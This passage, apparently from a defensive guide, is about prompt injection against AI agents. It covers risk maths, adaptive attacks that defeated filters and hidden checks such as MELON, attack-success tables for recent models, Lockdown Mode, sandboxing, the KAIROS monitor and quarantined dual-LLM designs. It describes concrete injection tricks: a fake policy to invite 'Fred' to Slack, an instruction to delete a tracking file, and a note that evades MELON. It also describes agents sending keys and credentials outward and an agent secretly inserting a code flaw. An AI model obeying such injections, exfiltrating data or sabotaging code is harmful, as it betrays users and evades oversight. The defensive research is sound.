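With *p* = 0.1% and *a* = 1,000, this comes to about 63%, so a defence that stops 999 of every 1,000 attacks will more likely than not let data out within the year.

Let *P* be the yearly chance of a leak with looser defences, *Q* the chance with strict isolation, *L* the loss from a leak, and *C* the extra yearly cost of the strict design, including the work it can no longer do. Strict isolation pays when

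(*P* − *Q*) × *L* > *C*.

*Q* is above zero because developers make mistakes and overlook channels. The table illustrates the rule with invented figures. In it, an attempt succeeds 0.1% of the time against looser defences and 0.001% against strict isolation, which costs an extra $50,000 a year.

| Attempts a year | Chance of a leak, looser defences | Chance of a leak, strict isolation | Loss above which strict isolation pays |
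|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.01% | $5.1 million |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.1% | $530,000 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.0% | $80,000 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 9.5% | $55,000 |

The break-even loss never falls below $50,000, because strict isolation can at best prevent a leak that was otherwise certain. Above $50,000, the choice depends heavily on the number of attempts. An application that could lose $1 million should keep looser defences if it faces ten attempts a year and switch to strict isolation if it faces a hundred.

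Few people know how many attempts to expect, so working backwards from the costs is often easier. If a leak would cost $1 million and strict isolation costs $50,000 a year, the strict design has to cut the yearly chance of a leak by five percentage points to break even. At a hundred attempts a year, looser defences would leave about that much risk if one attempt in 2,000 succeeded. The buyer can then ask the supplier for evidence that fewer than one attempt in 2,000 gets past its defences.

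If strict isolation would also prevent other losses, such as rogue payments, their expected value belongs on the same side as the leak.

### Where the rule goes wrong

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but a wording that fails once will often fail again. Suppose there is a 90% chance that attackers have nothing that works and a 10% chance that they have a method that succeeds 1% of the time. The average *p* is still 0.1%, but the chance of a leak over 1,000 attempts is about 10%, far below the 63% that the formula gives. The formula can therefore greatly overstate the risk for a single system. This is less reassuring for a supplier with thousands of customers, because a method that works on one of them may work on all of them in the same week.

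Adaptation has the opposite effect. Attackers who can see what fails will try something else, so *p* may rise during the year, and a value measured with a fixed set of old attacks will be too low. Valuable data also attracts more and better attempts, so a higher estimate of *L* should usually come with higher estimates of *a* and *p*.

A small success rate *p* is hard to establish, even when attackers don't adapt. If 300 independent test attacks all fail, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that it is no higher than 0.1% takes about 3,000 attacks, all of which must fail, and the result applies only to the kinds of attack tested. The number of attempts is also hard to estimate, because an organisation cannot count attacks it fails to recognise.

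The rule also counts a year with five leaks the same as a year with one. That is reasonable if the first leak does most of the damage, as when two thieves copy the same mailbox. If each leak exposes different people, a better estimate is the loss per leak times the expected number of leaks, *a* × *p*.

Because these inputs are so uncertain, it is more informative to run the rule twice, once with the most favourable plausible figures and once with the least favourable. If strict isolation is worthwhile in both cases, or in neither, more precise estimates would not change the decision. If the results differ, there is good reason to lean towards strict isolation, because outsiders would suffer much of the harm from a wrong guess.

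### When no price is acceptable

Some losses do not belong in this calculation. A police force, for example, should not weigh the lives of its informants against the cost of software. For data that identifies informants, which would rate as high impact under FIPS 199, the force can set a maximum yearly chance of a leak and reject any design that exceeds it, however much money the design saves.

A ceiling on risk is useful in practice because the people responsible have to state the risk they accept before anyone shows them the savings, and a busy department cannot later relax the ceiling for convenience. Any ceiling above zero still implies a price on lives, since a stricter one would cost more and save more of them.

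For small ceilings, the highest acceptable *p* is roughly the ceiling divided by the number of attempts. If the force accepts a yearly chance of one in 10,000 and expects 100 attempts, no more than one attempt in a million may succeed. Testers would need to see about three million attacks fail in a row to support that figure, and a new kind of attack could still make the result worthless. Test results alone cannot realistically show that a filter or a better-trained model meets this standard.

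The force would need strict isolation, and it would have to check the design for programming mistakes and forgotten channels. If it still cannot make a convincing case that the risk is below the ceiling, it should keep the informants' files away from the assistant.

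## Judging how far looser defences can be trusted

A police force protecting informants needs a failure rate too low for any test to confirm. Most organisations can accept more risk, so they may reasonably choose looser defences if those stop enough attacks. Suppliers often quote failure rates of 1% or 2%, and sometimes zero. The value of these figures depends mainly on how hard the testers tried to break the defence.

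### How training, marking and filters work

Labs train models to rank instructions by source. The developer's instructions outrank the user's, and instructions in text from a tool carry no authority. Google DeepMind (2025) used an automated attacker to plant effective injections in realistic scenarios, then fine-tuned Gemini to ignore them and carry out the user's original request. Attacks succeeded less often afterwards, and Gemini did its normal tasks about as well as before.

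Training doesn't make the model follow a rule every time, and the training examples cover a tiny part of what an attacker could write. If a stranger's email sounds enough like the accountant's own request, the model may still treat it as hers, as the gardening experiment suggested.

Marking, the method behind spotlighting, can be as simple as wrapping outside content in XML tags, which are labels like those in a web page's code. David C notes that even this can help. Prompt sandwiching, a related method, repeats the user's request after the untrusted text to make the model more likely to follow that request.

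The model still has to read the marked text to do its job, and an injection can exploit the user's request instead of competing with it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that defeated prompt sandwiching. According to the injected text, company policy required a one-time validation, inviting someone called Fred to the company's Slack workspace, before the agent could proceed with the user's request. A model that prioritises the user's task will invite Fred so that it can continue.

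Developers train filters on harmless prompts and known injections, then use them to check the assistant's input or output. But harmful instructions often look harmless. In one injection that got past a filter from the company Protect AI, the attacker wrote that staff had to log every calendar change by deleting a certain tracking file. Office assistants often delete files, so a filter strict enough to block that instruction would also block many genuine ones.

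Some filters use a check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. MELON runs the agent twice, the second time replacing the user's request with a harmless request to summarise the same tool results. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the call probably came from the tool results and not from the user, so MELON flags it. Nasr and colleagues' attack program evaded this check by adding a note telling any system that was only summarising the file to ignore the other instructions. The harmful call then appeared only in the real run, so MELON found no match to flag.

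Google combines several of these methods in Gemini and adds ordinary software that removes suspicious web addresses from the output. This can prevent a leak even after the model has followed an injected instruction, but only if the software recognises the address as suspicious.

### Human approval and fatigue

If the accountant's assistant asks her to approve 40 actions a day, she will get 10,000 requests over 250 working days, of which perhaps one is an attack. Checking each for ten seconds would take her about 28 hours a year, nearly all of it spent on harmless requests. She will probably start approving them without reading, which is the approval fatigue Willison predicted.

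A user who reads approval requests carefully can also approve an attack. With the Slack injection, she would see a request to invite Fred while the agent was working on a task she had set, and she might assume that the task required it.

Approval works better when requests are rare and a bad one is easy to recognise. The developer could let the assistant write to existing clients without asking and require approval only for new addresses, which might reduce 40 requests a day to two. The dialog should show the full address and everything the message contains. An injection could still send one client's records to another, so this arrangement suits an office whose clients are unlikely to be the attackers.

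A supplier can measure approval fatigue by mixing fake malicious requests in with the real ones and counting how many of them users approve, much as companies send their staff fake phishing emails. Without such a test, a buyer has no good reason to assume that user approval will catch most attacks.

### When the attacker knows the defence

An adaptive attacker studies a defence and keeps changing the attack until it gets through. Developers have mostly tested their defences against weaker attacks, using either a fixed collection of old attacks or a general-purpose attack program with little computing time. Nasr and colleagues, a team that includes researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked each of 12 recent defences with methods tuned to defeat it. Ten of these defences deal with prompt injection. The other two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, mainly target jailbreaks, in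 which users themselves try to get forbidden answers out of a model.

The automated attacks all worked in a loop. A program proposed several wordings, scored how close each came to succeeding, kept the best and used them to write the next batch. In the search version, an LLM suggested changes to wordings that had done well. In the reinforcement learning version, the team used feedback on the attacking LLM's attempts to update the model. A third version used the target model's gradients, which show how small changes to the input would alter the output, but the team found such attacks unreliable. The team also ran an online contest in which more than 500 people tried to break the defences by hand.

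The researchers gave the attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could withstand a determined attack, however much computation it took. The table gives their automated results.

| Defence | Type | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Marking | Over 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Training | 96% |
| StruQ | Training | Every case tested |
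| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 71% |
| MELON | Hidden check | 76%, or 95% when the attacker knew how it worked |
| Data Sentinel | Hidden check | Every case tested |
| RPO | Optimised prompt, for jailbreaks | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Training, for jailbreaks | 100% |

Some of the same defences had looked almost perfect against fixed attacks. On AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated tasks for agents, these attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the two marking methods and 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign. Anyone who relied on that 2% figure would have underestimated a determined attacker's success rate against MetaSecAlign by a factor of 48.

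The researchers used different tests for different defences, so the table doesn't show that PIGuard is the best of them. The automated results also aren't an upper limit on how often attacks can succeed. On a selected set of scenarios, the search program succeeded 69% of the time, while the human contestants together broke every scenario.

A stranger who emails the accountant has a harder job than these attackers did. The search program received each filter's confidence score after every attempt, whereas the stranger may never learn whether the email worked. But the stranger can subscribe to the same assistant, fill a mailbox with invented messages and test attacks there until one works. The human contestants also succeeded with limited feedback.

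Practising an injection helps an attacker less when they can't guess what else will be in the prompt. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes tests that include this difficulty. An attacking model generates injections, the system under attack returns a probability score, and the attacking model uses the score to improve its next attempt. Google then tries the finished injection on a varied set of conversations that the attacking model has never seen. To do well, the injection has to extract private information from almost any of them.

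David C argues that an attacker who has to refine an attack will leave a trail of failed tool calls, so an organisation that logs and reviews these calls may catch the attack early. But if the attacker tests the attack on a private account, only the supplier can see the failures.

Nasr and colleagues tested defences from 2025 and earlier, so their percentages don't apply to the models on sale now. They also point out that training can make a model meaningfully robust, at least against the kinds of attack used in training, if the developer keeps generating new attacks during it. OpenAI now trains its models in roughly this way.

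### Success rates for recent models

A system card is a lab's report on a model's abilities and safety. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) give figures for OpenAI's models. VentureBeat and the consultancy Digital Applied (2026) report figures from Anthropic's system cards.

| Model | Setting | Attempts | Successful attacks | Source |
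|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 200 | 0% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer through its screen | 1 | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same | Up to 200 | 78.6% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same, with added safeguards | Up to 200 | 57.1% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding | 200 per scenario | 2.09% | Digital Applied |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding | 200 per scenario | 0.41% | Digital Applied |
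| GPT-5.6 Sol | Injections in outside content | Average per query | 3.77% | TechRepublic |
| GPT-6 Astra | Injections in outside content | Average per query | 0.21% | OpenAI |

The eighteenfold drop from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra is real progress. The attacks came from GPT-Red, an automated agent that OpenAI built to look for weaknesses. OpenAI also used the GPT-Red approach to train Astra, so the model was tested by much the same attacker it had trained against. An attacker with a different style might do better. For jailbreaks, OpenAI also tested against attackers it had kept out of training, and the testing firm Gray Swan ran separate prompt injection tests for it.

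OpenAI also reports that Astra resisted 99.99% of direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions. This rate is weak evidence of how well Astra resists data theft by strangers, who have to work through emails, web pages and tool results, so a buyer would learn more from the rate for indirect attacks.

The success rate for a single attempt can be misleading. In the Opus 4.6 results, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt, but 78.6% had succeeded by the 200th when the attacker could keep trying. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have reached that level after only eight. The defences must therefore fail quickly in some situations and withstand many attempts in others. Nobody can calculate the result of a long campaign from a single-attempt rate, so a supplier has to measure both.

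How far a defence can be trusted also depends on what the agent is doing. In February 2026, Opus 4.6 was easy to fool when it operated a computer through its screen, although it resisted every attack in a restricted coding environment. A company choosing a browser agent can therefore learn almost nothing from the coding result about how well that agent will resist attacks.

Digital Applied's June 2026 figure of 0.41% for Fable 5 comes from adaptive attacks, but it could be either of two rates. If attackers broke 0.41% of the scenarios in 200 attempts each, the model was very resistant. If 0.41% of individual attempts succeeded, 200 independent attempts would have about a 56% chance of at least one success. A buyer should ask the supplier which rate the figure is.

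Attack success rates from different system cards are hard to compare. Opus 4.8's rate in coding is 2.09%, while the older Opus 4.6's is zero. The newer model may be easier to fool, or Anthropic may have made the test harder. Outside benchmarks help because they test several labs' models against the same attacks. Anthropic says Mythos 5, which is the same model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, had the best result so far on Gray Swan's benchmark. On Anthropic's own coding and computer-use safety tests, Mythos 5 ranked between Opus 4.8 and the earlier Mythos Preview, so it did not lead on every test.

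Google's figures from 2025 are closer to the accountant's situation because they include an email scenario. The attacker generated injections, discarded the failures and kept refining the promising ones. SecurityWeek reports that this succeeded 99.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and still succeeded 53.6% of the time against Gemini 2.5.

These models have successors, and anyone choosing Gemini 4 needs results for that model. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is the place to start for GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.2 has a section on prompt injection in agents, and Mowshowitz (2026) reviews the card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

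### Whether layers of looser defences are enough

The case for looser defences is that the rates are falling and that defences can be combined. Suppose a filter misses one injection in ten, the model obeys one in a hundred of those, and the user approves one in five of the resulting actions. Then only one injection in 5,000 does harm. Google also argues that layers force attackers to use methods that are easier to detect or take more resources. Many attackers will then give up, since they can find easier victims.

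The multiplication works only if the layers fail independently. An adaptive attacker looks for one wording that passes the filter, gets the model to comply and seems reasonable to the user. Nasr and colleagues got through even a combination of several filters. For Opus 4.6, the added safeguards cut the attack success rate over 200 attempts by only about a quarter. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters worth having because they are easy to install and block unsophisticated attacks.

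eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security as ChatGPT Atlas Faces Ongoing Prompt Injection Threats* (2025) reports that OpenAI updated its browser agent in December 2025 after its own testers found a new class of attacks, and that the company doesn't expect a complete fix for prompt injection. OpenAI's case for releasing the agent depends on finding and fixing weaknesses faster than attackers can exploit them.

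Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think heuristic protection will stay brittle. They believe untrusted text should be unable to trigger any consequential action by an agent that has read it, however good the model is. David C, writing for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, similarly advises developers to assume that an injection could do whatever an attacker with direct access to the agent's tools could do, and to concentrate on safeguards outside the model. He is wary of products that claim to "stop" prompt injection and prefers suppliers who can explain how theirs reduce it.

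David C also recommends a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. While reading a stranger's email, the accountant's assistant could then do only what the stranger could do, so it couldn't forward her mailbox.

Both sides accept that some attacks will succeed, but they disagree about how much effort attackers will make and how much damage one success would do. The answers depend on the application. A defence that stops casual attempts is probably good enough for a sports club's fixture list, because few people would spend a week working out how to steal it. A folder of merger plans could easily be worth that effort. For data like that, the results of adaptive attacks are a better guide than the average attack seen so far, and those results support the position of Beurer-Kellner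 and colleagues.

### What evidence to ask for at each level of harm

If a leak would do little harm, the supplier's published results are usually enough, provided they cover indirect attacks by an adaptive attacker in a similar setting. Results from fixed attacks aren't strong evidence even then, because weak attacks reveal little about how vulnerable a system is, as Google says of its own tests.

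For a moderate impact, the evidence should come from the application itself. A buyer can reasonably expect the following:

- The testers attacked the complete product, with the tools, filters and approval dialogs that customers will use.
- They knew how the defences worked and could change their attacks after each failure.
- People took part as well as programs, and some of the attackers had no role in training the model.
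- The supplier gives the success rate for one attempt and for a long series of attempts.
- A person checked the results, because the models that often grade such tests can make mistakes or be fooled.
- The supplier repeats the tests whenever it changes the model or adds a tool.

It also helps to know how much each defence contributes. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) presents an adaptive method, from a study of 14 models, that isolates one variable at a time. A supplier could do the same by switching off one defence and leaving everything else unchanged. If the attack success rate barely changes, the buyer shouldn't pay much for that defence.

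The measured rate then has to be low enough for the loss at stake. In the earlier example, with a $1 million leak and 100 attempts a year, looser defences were the better choice only if fewer than about one attempt in 2,000 succeeded. GPT-6 Astra's measured rate of 0.21% is about one in 480. Most real attackers are probably less skilled than GPT-Red, and an agent that obeys an injection won't always leak anything, so the rate in practice could be well below one in 2,000. The supplier would have to show that with tests of its own product.

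Trusting looser defences with the accountant's mailbox would require this level of evidence, which a small practice is unlikely to get from a supplier. She could still use the assistant if it had fewer ways to send data out. If a client's safety depends on a document in the mailbox, the impact of a leak is high, and no success rate measured so far would justify relying on looser defences alone. Such defences would still be useful behind strict isolation, where they could stop some attacks that exploit a programming mistake.

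## When cutting outward channels is enough

The accountant mainly wants to know what is in her unread mail, and her assistant can tell her that without sending anything to anyone. Its developer can therefore let a single model run the assistant and read strangers' emails, provided the model has no way to send data out. The stranger's hidden paragraph may still take over the model, but the model can't send the accountant's data to the attacker.

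Cutting outward channels is a form of strict isolation. It usually takes less work to build than a dual-LLM design, since the developer only has to remove or restrict tools, not build an orchestrator. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, argues that the outward channel is by far the easiest part of the lethal trifecta to restrict without making a system much less useful. An email assistant needs private data and incoming mail to be useful, but it can do a good deal without contacting outsiders.

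### Lockdown Mode in ChatGPT

ChatGPT has offered this kind of restriction as an optional setting since February 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it for the Enterprise, Edu, Healthcare and Teachers plans, where an administrator chooses which members get it. On June 4 OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts, including free ones, and to Business accounts that customers set up themselves. These users turn it on in their security settings.

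In February OpenAI said that most people did not need Lockdown Mode, which it intended for a small group of highly security-conscious users, such as executives or security teams at prominent organisations. In June it broadened that group to include anyone who wants a more cautious ChatGPT for work with sensitive information. An accountant with 300 clients' tax records fits the June description better than the February one.

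With live web browsing, an injection could make ChatGPT send details of the conversation to an attacker's site in a web address. In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT can read only cached (stored) copies of web pages, and no live request leaves OpenAI's network. The model may still follow the injected instructions, but its request never reaches the attacker's site. The tradeoff is that search results may be old or missing.

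OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the help page for the setting, lists the restrictions.

| Feature | Effect of Lockdown Mode | What still works |
|---|---|---|
| Web browsing | No live requests | Cached pages |
| Images | ChatGPT may not show them in ordinary answers or fetch them from the web | Uploading and generating images |
| Deep research, which writes long reports from web sources | Off | Searching cached pages |
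| Agent mode, which operates websites for the user | Off | Nothing |
| Canvas, a workspace for text and code | Users cannot let its code connect to the network | Canvas without a connection |
| File downloads | ChatGPT cannot download files to analyse | Files the user uploads |
| Connected apps, on personal and self-serve Business accounts | No live access or changes that conflict with the setting's protections | Whatever does not conflict |

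The setting doesn't change memory, file uploads or conversation sharing. It also doesn't affect whether OpenAI may use conversations to improve its models, so someone worried about OpenAI's own copies has to change that permission separately.

### Grading apps by who can see the result

In workspaces that an organisation manages, Lockdown Mode does not automatically turn off connected apps, such as those for mail or shared documents. The administrator chooses which apps, and which actions within them, people in Lockdown Mode can use, so the protection it gives can vary widely between companies.

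OpenAI grades app actions largely by whether an attacker could see the side effects, and it grades none of them as low risk. Every action in an untrusted app is high risk. Writing through a trusted app is also high risk if the administrator can't confirm that the result is hidden from attackers, but medium risk if only trusted people can see it. Reading from a trusted app is safer than writing because it changes nothing, but it is still medium risk because it supplies private data that could leak through another channel. Searching an index that the administrator manages is also medium risk, since it reduces live requests to outside services but can still expose sensitive information.

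By this standard, posting a note where only the accountant's business partners can read it is medium risk, while adding the same note to a document she shares with clients is high risk. An administrator who approves "comments" as a single action will miss this difference. The risk level can also change while the assistant's settings stay the same, for instance when a partner invites a client into a private channel.

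### What Lockdown Mode leaves open

OpenAI does not guarantee that Lockdown Mode prevents exfiltration. It says that data could still leave through enabled apps, unforeseen combinations of features, or newly discovered techniques. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) reports that the security firm Check Point bypassed Lockdown Mode through another feature of the application, and that OpenAI fixed the flaw on September 18, 2026. Earlier that year, Check Point had found another previously unknown way to extract conversations from ChatGPT. OpenAI fixed that flaw on February 20, and The Hacker News (2026) reported no evidence of malicious use.

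Such flaws are easier to fix than a model's tendency to obey injected text, because rewording the injection will not reopen a route the developer has closed. But the developer first has to know the route exists.

Lockdown Mode also doesn't stop injections from causing wrong answers. Suppose the accountant uploads an invoice and asks whether its bank details match the supplier's usual ones. Hidden text in the invoice could make ChatGPT say yes, and she might then pay a criminal, even though no data has left the conversation.

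Lockdown Mode does not affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so a company that uses the mode for its programmers must restrict Codex separately. On personal and self-serve Business accounts, users can turn the mode off for a single chat. They are most likely to do this when they need a live website or an app, which may be exactly when the chat contains both private data and untrusted content.

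Willison welcomed Lockdown Mode because its limits do not depend on an AI that an attacker could fool. He also inferred from the mode's existence that ChatGPT's default settings do not reliably stop a sufficiently determined attacker from stealing data. That seems right, though OpenAI does have other defences on by default, including some against leaks through web addresses. Willison also quoted Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, who said that the mode is not for everyone but is worth the lost functionality for people at higher risk because of who they are, what they work on or what data they handle.

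### Sandboxes and approved destinations

Removing tools is not enough for an agent that can write and run programs, because a program can open its own network connection. The developer has to run the agent in a sandbox that either blocks every connection or allows connections only to approved destinations (an allowlist).

*Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) compared an allowlist with written warnings to the model. The researchers gave a small open model, Qwen2.5 7B, a secret key and asked it to summarise a web page containing text that told it to send the key to an outside site. Without defences, the model sent the key in all 30 runs. When told never to follow instructions from web content, it still did so in 67% of runs. Tags marking the page as untrusted made no difference on their own, and combining them with the instruction lowered the rate to 57%. With an allowlist, the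 model tried to send the key in every run, but the software blocked every attempt.

The attacker's site was not on the allowlist, so the experiment shows that the block worked but not how hard an allowlist is to evade. The researchers also made the attack easy by placing the key in the model's prompt, and current models would probably obey the attack's crude instructions less often. In a larger set of 480 runs, 95% of the successful attacks left the final answer looking harmless, so a user reading it would have had no reason to suspect a theft.

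The block also has to work when the request seems to come from the user. InfoQ (2026) describes a test at Anthropic in which a phishing message led an employee to give the coding agent Claude Code a plausible instruction to fetch cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. A network block would have stopped the transfer, but a dual-LLM design might also have failed because its planner treats the user's request as trusted.

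Codex and Claude Code both support these restrictions. The cloud version of Codex has internet access turned off by default, which Willison considers sensible. Developers who turn it on can limit which sites Codex contacts and which types of request it makes, and OpenAI's *Agent internet access* recommends allowing only what the task needs. Even if only read requests are allowed, data can still leave in the web addresses that Codex requests. When Codex runs on a developer's own computer, network access is also off by default, and OpenAI's rules on allowed destinations can cover every program that the agent's commands start.

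Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a sandbox for Claude Code that reaches the internet only through a proxy, a relay program that checks each destination. The proxy runs outside the sandbox, so an agent under an attacker's control can't simply switch it off. But Anthropic warns that the proxy does not inspect what a connection carries. When Claude Code tries to reach a new site, the user can approve it permanently. A site permanently approved for a harmless task stays open when the agent later handles private files.

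Attackers may also be able to receive data at an approved site, as the leak from Claude Cowork showed. PromptArmor advises particular care when approving a whole cloud platform, because any customer, including an attacker, can create a matching address. A developer can avoid this by approving only the address the agent needs.

Running the sandbox offline removes the need to choose safe sites. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) describes a security design for agents on Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. The design starts by blocking all traffic in both directions. It then lets the agent reach a few named services, typically including the model, but the sandbox that runs the agent's code usually gets no outside access. If a task needs the internet, its requests have to go through a proxy that inspects them and an approval step.

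An agent that uses a hosted model is never completely offline, because its prompts still go to the model's supplier. An organisation that cannot accept this, such as the police force with its informants' files, would have to run a model on its own machines.

Developers should also test that an "offline" sandbox has no network access. GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing* records a bug, since repaired, that could let programs reach the network when the list of approved sites was empty, a setting someone might have chosen to block all connections. A simple test is to have a program inside the sandbox request a page from a server the developer owns, then check whether the request arrives. Security teams can also log which connections OpenAI's Codex proxy allows and refuses, and a refused request to an unfamiliar site may be the first sign of an injection.

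### Checking each request at the boundary

A short allowlist is of little use to an agent that has to browse widely or write to new people. Lan and colleagues point out that ordinary sandboxing does little when web requests are part of the agent's job, because the tool is working as intended. The difficulty is telling whether a request carries out the user's task or the injected instructions.

*KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) uses a monitor that checks each action before it takes effect. The agent runs in a small virtual machine, and every network request and every change to the user's working files must pass through the monitor outside it. Scripts that the agent writes go through the same checks as ordinary tool calls.

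The operator writes a policy naming the trusted sources, the sensitive data and the recipients cleared to receive it. The monitor refuses any action the policy forbids outright. Otherwise it checks whether the values that control the action, such as a recipient or a web address, came from a trusted source, and whether the recipient may see the data. If the accountant names a recipient in her request and the message contains only public information, the monitor releases the message. If the address came from a stranger's email, the monitor defers the decision.

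The agent can often continue while a decision is pending. The monitor saves file changes in a temporary copy and holds outgoing messages, giving the agent a placeholder reply. If the agent needs the actual response, as when it fetches a web page, it has to wait. A second language model or a person compares the held actions with the user's task and what the agent has done since, and releases or refuses them. Neither can release an action that the policy refuses outright.

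On the AgentDojo tasks, with GPT-4.1 as the agent, Kairos reduced the attack success rate from 47.0% to 2.7%. The agent completed 85.1% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 82.7% without the monitor. Hempel and colleagues also tested a strict version that refused every action the policy could not approve by itself. Attack success hardly changed, but the agent completed only 42.7% of the tasks. The second model therefore let the agent complete about twice as many tasks, with little measurable loss of security.

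The 2.7% figure is not a guarantee, because the second model has to read untrusted text to make its decision, and an attacker can use that text to try to persuade it. In a separate test with a weaker agent model, injections that an automated attacker had rewritten to get past Kairos succeeded 8.8% of the time, compared with 52.4% when the agent had no defence. The successful injections targeted tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document. The monitor also recognises sensitive data by matching text, so it could miss data that the agent had encoded first.

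Both tests used simulated tools connected to Kairos through an adapter, so the attack rates do not come from agents working inside the virtual machine. The researchers measured the delay on the real file and network channels, where the monitor added about 1.9 milliseconds to each file operation and 1.15 milliseconds to each permitted request. A job with 1,000 file operations and 100 permitted requests would take about two seconds longer, plus any time spent waiting for the second model. The second model increased token use by 17.7% on ordinary tasks and 33.6% under attack.

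### The test for moving on

An assistant usually does several tasks, and cutting channels may be enough for only some of them. For each outward channel, the developer can note which tasks would stop working if it were closed. If users can do without those tasks, the developer doesn't need a more complicated design. The value of the lost tasks is the main part of the cost *C* in the break-even rule.

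The test for any task that users can't give up is whether it needs to combine private data, untrusted content and a message to an outsider. The table applies this test to the accountant's assistant.

| Task | Private data | Untrusted content | Message to an outsider | Is cutting channels enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise unread mail | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, if the display blocks outside images and links |
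| File attachments in clients' folders | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, if outsiders can't open the folders |
| Look up a tax rule | No | Yes | Only web requests | Yes, with cached pages or in a separate session without her files |
| Send a weekly summary to her business partner | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, if software fixes the address and sends plain text |
| Answer a client's question from the client's records | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

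The separate session for tax rules follows Meta's Rule of Two, so it must start without saved memories or earlier conversations. The partner's summary must be plain text so it cannot load outside images.

Cutting outward channels won't work for an assistant that answers client emails, because the task requires sending replies outside the office. Those replies draw on private records, and a stranger could have written the email being answered. An allowlist that limits replies to existing clients could still let one client obtain another's records.

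If a user sends ten replies a day, human approval is probably the simplest solution. The assistant drafts each reply, and she checks the recipient and contents before sending it herself. An office that sends hundreds a day would need a quarantined design, because nobody would have time to read every draft properly.

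## How the quarantined designs work

If nobody checks each message before it goes out, software has to prevent a stranger's email from controlling what the assistant sends or to whom. The quarantined designs do this in different ways, which are easiest to compare by following one request through each.

Suppose an employee tells her assistant, "Send the Project X summary to my manager." Her mailbox contains three emails about the project: a progress report from a colleague, a question from the manager, and a message from a stranger. The stranger's message has a hidden instruction to send the newest email in the mailbox to an outside address.

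The planner has to send a summary of emails it must not read, and how well it is protected depends on the form in which it receives the summary.

### What the planner may see

In the loosest version, the quarantined LLM writes a summary in ordinary prose and the planner reads it. The stranger's instruction can survive this step, for example by making the quarantined LLM add a sentence claiming that the user also wants the newest email sent to a certain address. The attack then fails only if the planner disregards that sentence. Because no software blocks the attack, this version is a weaker defence, even though it uses two models.

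*ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) tested this version on teams of AI agents. The quarantined LLM summarised the result of every tool call and was told to ignore any instructions in it. The planner saw only the summary. In one test, GPT-5.4 agents fixed bugs in shared code while one of them had secret orders to insert a security flaw. That agent succeeded in 72% of 50 runs without a defence and in 48% with the summaries, a difference the paper does not mark as statistically significant. A separate model that checked every action cut the rate to 12%. When two agents were each told to insert half of a flaw, the summaries lowered their success rate from 30% to 24%, which could easily be chance.

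These results are only weak evidence about the stranger's email, because in both tests the harmful orders were in the agents' own prompts, which the quarantined LLM never processes. ORBIT can also hide instructions in files and web pages, but Hagag and colleagues did not report results for that attack. When a user openly asked a browser agent built on Qwen3-235B to do something harmful, the free summaries cut the success rate from 36% to 9%, but they also made the coding agents worse at their ordinary work. A buyer considering a two-model product should therefore ask what the planner reads.

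A stricter version gives the planner only values in a fixed format, such as yes or no, a number, or one item from a list. If the question is whether any email reports a delay, the stranger can make the answer wrong but can't fit an instruction into it. The format has to be narrow, because a free-text field can carry an entire injection. The stranger can still supply the wrong address in a field that accepts only email addresses.

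In the strictest version, as in Willison's original scheme, the planner gets only a variable name, such as $SUMMARY, and asks the orchestrator to send the variable's contents to the manager. The orchestrator stops the attack because it takes no tool requests from the quarantined LLM, but the stranger can still distort the summary.

The drawback is that the planner can't react to what the emails contain. "Book a meeting if the project is late" is a data-dependent task, meaning that the system can't determine the right actions until it has read the data. For such tasks, the planner needs at least a yes-or-no answer about the data.

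### Six patterns, from strict to loose

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six patterns for agents that have to handle hostile text. Ordered roughly by how little that text can influence, they are:

1. Action-selector: the model picks commands from a fixed menu and never sees their results. It could run a ready-made command that sends the manager the latest report, but it could not write a summary.
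2. Map-reduce: a separate isolated model reads each email and returns a checked value, such as whether the email concerns Project X. The stranger can get one email wrongly counted but can't affect how the system treats the others.
3. Code-then-execute: the planner writes a complete program before any model reads the emails, and isolated models process the text as the program runs.
4. Dual LLM: the planner works with variable names and checked values, and can choose its next step after seeing a checked value.
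5. Plan-then-execute: the model commits to a list of tool calls, here a mailbox search and a message, and then reads the emails itself. The stranger can't add a call but can change anything the plan left open, such as the text of the message.
6. Context-minimisation: the system turns the user's words into a query and then deletes them, so an attack in those words can't affect the final answer. This stops a customer from talking a sales chatbot into a discount, but it does nothing about a stranger's email.

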